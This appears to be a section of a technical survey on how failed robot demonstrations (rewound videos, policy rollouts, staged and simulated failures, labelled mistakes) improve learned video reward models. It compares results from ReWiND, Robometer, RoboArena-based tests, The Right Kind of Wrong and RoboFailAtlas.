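Most of the methods described so far learn a reward for a single task from recordings of that task. Robot researchers increasingly train one reward model for many tasks instead. This model is a neural network that takes a video and a written instruction, such as "put the mug in the dishwasher", and gives each frame a score, usually from 0 to 1. A robot can then use those scores as rewards while it practises, so nobody has to write a reward function.

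An IRL learner may need failed attempts to infer what the person was trying to do. A video reward model is given the goal in its instruction, but it still needs failures to learn what falls short of that goal and what people object to even when the task gets done.

Few of the failures in this research come from a person trying to do a task and failing, which is what "failed demonstration" has meant so far. Some are robot failures, where a trained policy attempts the task and fails. Others are staged failures, where a person or a script fails on purpose. Researchers also make synthetic failures by editing recordings of successes, which takes the least effort. Evidence about one kind doesn't necessarily apply to another.

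### Why successes teach that motion means progress

The simplest way to train a video reward model uses only successful demonstrations. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) sets the target score for frame t of a T-frame video to t ÷ T and trains the network to reduce the squared difference between its scores and these targets. In an eight-frame video of someone putting a mug in the dishwasher, the targets rise from 1/8 to 1. Nobody has to label anything, so the method works on a collection of successes of any size.

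In such data, time, movement and progress always rise together. Suppose a robot drops the mug at the dishwasher door on the last of eight frames. The first seven frames look like a success, so the score climbs to about 7/8. The last frame shows an arm at the dishwasher, which in every training video meant the task was finished. A network that has learned to track the arm instead of the mug will score this frame close to 1, and no example in its training data penalises that shortcut. Tien and colleagues found a similar error in their feeding robot, whose reward favoured moving the spoon in one direction over bringing it close to the mouth.

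A network can even score a video by counting frames instead of using the picture. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues mark the position of only the first frame. A test on successful videos alone would have favored marking every frame, which raised the rank correlation between scores and time from 0.79 to 0.85 in successful videos of new tasks. But marking every frame also made the model worse at putting failed, nearly successful and successful attempts in order, and that correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

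Zhang and colleagues also pair videos with the wrong instruction and set every target to 0. This helps the network tell tasks apart, but it doesn't help it tell good attempts at a task from bad ones.

### Successes played backwards

To supply bad attempts, Zhang and colleagues rewind videos. They cut a successful video at a random frame and add some of the earlier frames in reverse order, with targets that fall. If they cut the eight-frame video at frame 6 and rewind three frames, the targets are

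1/8, 2/8, 3/8, 4/8, 5/8, 6/8, 5/8, 4/8, 3/8

If the cut comes just as a robot grasps a cup, the edited video looks as if the robot grasped the cup and then dropped it.

They tested the method in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They trained the reward model on five demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection. For the test, they trained policies on 17 other tasks and saved some of the policies' failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. The table shows how well each version of the reward model ranked these attempts, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking.

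| Version of ReWiND | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.82 |
| Without the Open X-Embodiment recordings | 0.76 |
| Without extra wordings of the instructions | 0.62 |
| Without rewound videos | 0.56 |
| Without demonstrations from the test environment | 0.18 |

Rewinding made a large difference to how the model scored real robot failures, even though the model had never trained on any. Demonstrations from the robot's own surroundings mattered even more, and varied wording mattered nearly as much.

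The rewards were also good enough to train with. On a real two-armed robot, about an hour of practice with these rewards raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while practice with an older model's rewards raised it from 8% to 10%. A person signalled each success, so the learned rewards weren't the robot's only feedback.

A rewound video of a successful run can only show the robot's progress being reversed step by step, so it can't show failures such as a broken mug, a puddle on the floor or the wrong object in the gripper.

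### Robometer: comparing failed runs instead of scoring them

Real failures show these things, but they are hard to score frame by frame. A robot might approach the mug, grasp it, lose it and then hover, and t ÷ T would be the wrong score for most of that video. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by labelling a failed run only as worse than a successful run at the same task, without stating how far it got.

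Their model, Robometer, starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. Further training reduces the sum of three errors:

progress error + success error + comparison error

The progress error compares the frame scores of successful runs with t ÷ T, and the success error penalizes wrong predictions of whether the task is complete at each frame. For the comparison error, the network predicts which of two videos better follows an instruction. A pair may contain a success and a failure at the same task, runs at two different tasks, or a forward clip and a rewound one. Every video in a pair has eight frames, so the network can't use length to choose between them.

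Most failed runs have no progress targets. The exception is a dataset in which people graded partial success, where the grade becomes the target for the last frame. An ungraded failure affects the progress scores only because the same network produces both the scores and the comparisons.

Viewing both videos together differs from the Bradley–Terry comparisons in T-REX, which score each clip separately and then compare the totals. An appendix to *Robometer* (2026) compares the two approaches on robots and scenes that were not in the training data. The measure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model puts every pair of runs in the right order, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it reverses every pair. Viewing both videos together gave 0.64, while the Bradley–Terry version gave 0.33.

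The training set has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Its failures come from policies acting on their own and from datasets built for failure detection. To measure what the failures add, Liang and colleagues trained versions of the model without them. They ran this test once in a simulator with a small dataset and once with the full dataset on the unfamiliar robots and scenes. "Gap" is the difference between the final scores of successful and failed runs.

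| Training | Simulator: τ | Simulator: gap | New robots: τ | New robots: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Successes, progress and comparisons | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Successes and failures, progress and comparisons | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Comparisons helped even without real failures, because rewound videos and mismatched tasks still supplied pairs to compare. Adding real failures helped further, and in the simulator it helped more than the comparisons had. But the 1,929 failed runs there also more than doubled the training set from 1,709 successes, so some of the improvement may come simply from having more data.

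Researchers usually test a reward model by checking whether its scores rise steadily during successful videos. The results of this test barely differed between the three versions, with correlations of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94 on the new robots.

Synthetic failures helped *Robometer* more than recorded ones. When the researchers removed one kind of pair at a time, performance fell most without rewound videos, and less without pairs that included real suboptimal runs. One likely reason is that any success can be rewound, while only some datasets contain failures.

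Failures also did little to help a network that couldn't already interpret video well. Liang and colleagues enlarged ReWiND's network, which is much smaller than a vision-language model, and trained it on the same failures and comparisons. Its τ was −0.14 in the simulator and 0.01 on the new robots.

In two simulated tasks, policies learned faster with rewards from the version trained on failures than with rewards from the other two. On a real robot, practice with Robometer's rewards raised the success rate at putting a bowl on a table from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward, an earlier model that grades progress from 1 to 5. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The real-robot results are more impressive than the simulated ones, but they can't show how much the failures contributed, because the two models differ in design as well as in training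 data.

Liang and colleagues trained policies on a mixture of expert and noisy, suboptimal demonstrations, using Robometer to score every frame. These policies had an average success rate 2.4 times that of policies trained with the next best reward. In this setup, the reward model takes the place of a return filter, and it can give some credit to a good stretch of a bad recording.

### What human raters object to

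A robot can complete a task in an unacceptable way. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested whether reward models detect this, using ratings from RoboArena. In that project, evaluators at several sites run robot policies and grade each run from 0 to 100. The test covered 723 tasks with two to six runs each, and all the failures were by robots.

Tian and colleagues tested three models: ReWiND, retrained on successful demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment; GVL, which uses a general vision-language model (here GPT-5) to score a video's frames in shuffled order; and Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model with extra training on progress labels. For each pair of runs that the evaluator had graded differently, they checked whether the model gave a higher total reward to the run with the higher grade.

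On pick-and-place tasks, the models matched people's judgments on 72% to 77% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was in the low or middle 60% range for turning objects and pouring, and 52% to 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. The figures for harder tasks are less certain because 427 of the 723 tasks were pick-and-place, while only 47 involved tools and 30 involved pouring.

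When the models were wrong, their scores tended to be too high. In a separate recording, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and set it down without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but the scores from all three models kept rising. In another, a robot poured some nuts onto the plate and some onto the table, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

### Telling the model about failures, or showing it

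Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt, which requires no retraining. They added the information in three stages:

1. Written descriptions of common failures at the task, which a language model condensed from the evaluators' comments.
2. The same descriptions with images from real failed runs.
3. The descriptions, the images and a score for each moment of a failed run.

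The written descriptions made little or no difference. Adding images improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where failures are usually easy to see, such as when the robot has grabbed the wrong object. Images weren't enough on tool use, since a run could look fine until the robot dropped the wiper. Adding the scores improved accuracy by about 10% even on tool use and pouring.

Those scores came from GVL itself. For each pair of runs, Tian and colleagues used GVL to score both runs ten times, and kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the human preference. They then used the scores of the less preferred run as the example. A single human judgement about a pair could therefore select a whole sequence of scores.

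The experiment has two weaknesses. The examples came from the same tasks as the test runs, so the experiment doesn't show that learning from failures on one task helps a model on another. All the added examples were failures, so part of the benefit might have come from seeing any scored examples of the task.

Tian and colleagues consider four reasons why more failure data might be the wrong remedy. The most natural is that vision-language models have already been trained on many accidents from the internet. They reply that general footage doesn't show which robot behaviour people would mark down, or by how much. Their results support this, because GPT-5's training data must have included many spills, yet it still gave the nut spill a good score.

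An alternative explanation is that cameras miss important information, such as force, touch and sound. Tian and colleagues respond that people can judge these runs without feeling the forces. That is reasonable when a lid visibly hits a bowl. It is less convincing when a grip is about to slip, and Liang and colleagues list contact forces and grasp stability among the things Robometer can't detect until they have a visible effect.

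One could also leave the data unchanged and have the model output its uncertainty. But someone has to check those outputs, and nobody can estimate the rate of false positives, meaning bad runs with high scores, from good runs alone.

The last alternative is to replace learned rewards with rules that a computer can check, for example that the lid must never touch the bowl. Tian and colleagues concede that such rules are easier to debug and need less data, but say they have been hard to extend to everything that can happen in an ordinary room. They expect rules and learned rewards to work together. Someone also has to think of the bowl before writing the rule, whereas a rater can object to the collision after seeing it.

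### Four sources of failures compared

If failures help, a laboratory has to decide which ones to collect. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared four sources of failures, using one robot arm on five tasks: putting a spoon on a plate, putting a roll of tape in a box, taking the lid off a pot, pouring from a cup and stacking cups.

| Source | How the failure comes about | Kind of failure | Recordings per task |
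|---|---|---|---|
| Kinesthetic teaching | An operator moves the arm through a mistake by hand, resets the objects and replays the motion on camera | Staged on the robot | 5 |
| Policy rollouts | The robot policy π0 attempts the task | Robot's own | About 20 |
| Human video | A person makes the mistake with their own hands | Staged by a person | 20 |
| Simulation | A script spoils a successful run in a simulated copy of the scene | Staged in simulation | 30 |

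Each staged set includes one success, and the policy rollouts include any successes the policy achieved. None of the failures comes from a person who was trying to succeed.

Kinesthetic teaching takes the most work per recording, because the operator performs every mistake and then replays it. Policy rollouts take roughly half as long to collect. Human video needs no robot. Once someone has built the simulated scene, the script can produce failures with almost no further work, such as releasing an object early or stopping halfway. Each recording has a grade from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. People graded the recordings from the first three sources, and the simulator graded its own by counting how many of five milestones the run reached.

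Thiruvenkadam and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on each source, producing four adapted reward models. They then used these models and the original to train π0 further on three of the tasks with DSRL, which leaves the policy itself unchanged and learns to choose the random noise from which it generates actions. The reward combined Robometer's progress score with a person's signal that the task was done. They tested each resulting policy in 20 trials per task.

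Average success after training was 40% with the original reward model and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted models. Kinesthetic teaching gave the highest success rate, but human video and simulation were competitive even though they showed human hands or artificial scenes.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On the pot lid task, training with the original reward model already led to 80% success, compared with 70% to 100% for the adapted models. On pouring, the original model led to 35% success and the model adapted with simulated failures led to 60%. On cup stacking, training with the original model reduced the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%.

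The scores suggest why. In a scene with some cups already stacked, the original model gave a progress score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved anything. In a failed pouring run that a person graded 0.4, its score rose to 0.77 in response to the cup's motion alone. Robometer had trained on many failures, but not on failures at these tasks in this room.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

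Much of the overall difference comes from the large drop in cup stacking after training with the original model. If cup stacking had stayed at 45%, the original model's average would have been 53% instead of 40%, still below every adapted model but only 7 points below the weakest.

The ranking of the four sources is less certain. Each average is from 60 trials, so the 13-point difference between the best and worst sources is only about one and a half standard errors. Variation between training runs adds uncertainty.

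It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from failures. The adapted models were trained on successful recordings from these tasks as well, and none of the robot experiments used a model adapted only to successes. Such a model might also have learned that the cups on the table at the start were not a sign of progress.

More failures were not always better. To test this cheaply, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues built a benchmark of 250 graded runs by two other robot policies and checked how well each reward model ordered them. With five recordings per task, all four sources improved on the original model. Kinesthetic teaching helped most, followed by human video, which beat the robot's own failures at ordering runs. Larger amounts gave mixed results:

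- Ten policy rollouts per task worked as well as five kinesthetic recordings, but 20 gave worse results than no adaptation at all.
- Human video worked about equally well at every amount from 5 to 20.
- Simulated failures helped up to ten per task, and made the model worse than the original at 25 to 30.

The harm from 20 rollouts may have come from longer training rather than from the extra failures themselves. The researchers trained for three steps per recording, so doubling the data also doubled the number of training steps. A model that trains for longer on a few narrow tasks may lose some of its general ability, whatever the recordings show. Testing this would require varying the amount of data while holding the number of steps fixed.

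Realism mattered more as the amount of simulated data grew. With five recordings per task, plain textureless scenes were as useful as realistic ones. With ten, the realistic scenes improved the model further, while the plain ones made it worse than the original model. The two versions ran in different simulators, so appearance may not be the only cause of the difference.

The robot experiments used the amount of data that had worked best on the benchmark, so their results apply to a team that has 250 graded runs for deciding how much data to use. A team that trained on all its failures might have done worse than one that discarded them all.

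Even that benchmark predicted the robot's performance poorly. Across the 15 combinations of reward model and task, robot success had a correlation of 0.40 with ordering accuracy and 0.24 with success detection. With so few combinations, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The benchmark did show the original model's trouble with the cups, so it can help identify a badly broken reward, but it was not a reliable way to choose between decent ones. This also weakens the evidence from Robometer's ablations and the RoboArena ratings, because most of that evidence measures how well a model orders recorded runs.

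GVL received five graded examples in its prompt and barely responded to any of the sources. Tian and colleagues had obtained improvements with the same method, but they used a stronger language model and supplied written descriptions with the images, and their largest improvements came from scores for each moment. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used GPT-4o, an old model by then, and gave each whole run a single grade, such as 0.4, which doesn't show where the run went wrong.

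### Labelling what went wrong

*RoboFailAtlas* gives the best evidence that the label matters as much as the failure. All of its failures come from a robot policy called π0.5, running in simulation. For 29,500 of the runs, the researchers recorded when each mistake happened, which of 36 types it was, which of 15 conditions the robot left unmet and whether the robot recovered. Google's Gemini drafted these labels and people checked some of them. The drafts matched a human reference 82.2% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

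They trained two reward models on the same runs, about 70% of which were failures. The task-only model learned to predict progress and success. The structured model also learned to predict the types of mistake and the unmet conditions, and its reward subtracts a penalty for each:

reward = change in progress + success at the end − mistakes − unmet conditions

A perfect run earns about 2, with 1 from progress and 1 from success. The penalties are much smaller, at most 0.10 per run for mistakes and 0.05 for unmet conditions.

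The researchers then trained policies for five simulated tasks with each reward and tested them on 100 fixed scenes per task.

| Reward used for training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 38.0% |
| Success predictions from a model with five times as much data | 38.6% |
| Task-only model | 40.0% |
| The simulator's own success signal | 40.8% |
| Structured model | 50.6% |

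The task-only model had trained on thousands of failures, yet its reward was no better than a plain success signal. Naming the mistakes raised average success by 10.6 points. A large number of runs didn't make up for the missing detail. The model in the second row trained on 118,354 runs labelled only as successes or failures, and its reward barely changed the policy's performance.

Accuracy on recorded runs again did not show which reward was best. The model with the most data predicted success best, and the task-only model scored progress with less error than the structured one.

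The structured model's advantage over the simulator's signal was 24 points for adjusting a bottle and 15 for pressing a stapler, but it averaged about 3 for the other three tasks. These results come from a single simulator, and the reward model had trained on the same tasks that the policies were practising.

### Corrections that start from a failure

Failures can also show which successful demonstrations are worth collecting. *RoboFailAtlas* used the labels to find the actions that a policy most often got wrong, then trained the policy further on matching segments of successful demonstrations, so it never copied a failed run. Average success on the five simulated tasks rose from 38.0% to 46.2%, while training on the same amount of randomly chosen segments raised it to only 39.6%.

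They tried a similar idea on a real robot arm with two tasks, stacking two blocks and placing a block in a basket. After training a first policy on ordinary successful demonstrations, they noted how it failed, for example by missing a grasp or dropping the block. Operators then recorded corrections that started from those failed positions and finished the task. A second set of new demonstrations started from normal positions. The two sets had equal amounts of expert action data, and the researchers trained a copy of the first policy on each set for the same length of time.

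Over 50 trials per task, the policy trained on corrections succeeded about 86% of the time and the one trained on ordinary demonstrations about 79%. The 7-point difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so it is suggestive at best. The comparison also tested data for training a policy rather than a reward model. The robot supplied the failures and people supplied the successful endings, so the result did not depend on the operators' own failed attempts, if there were any.
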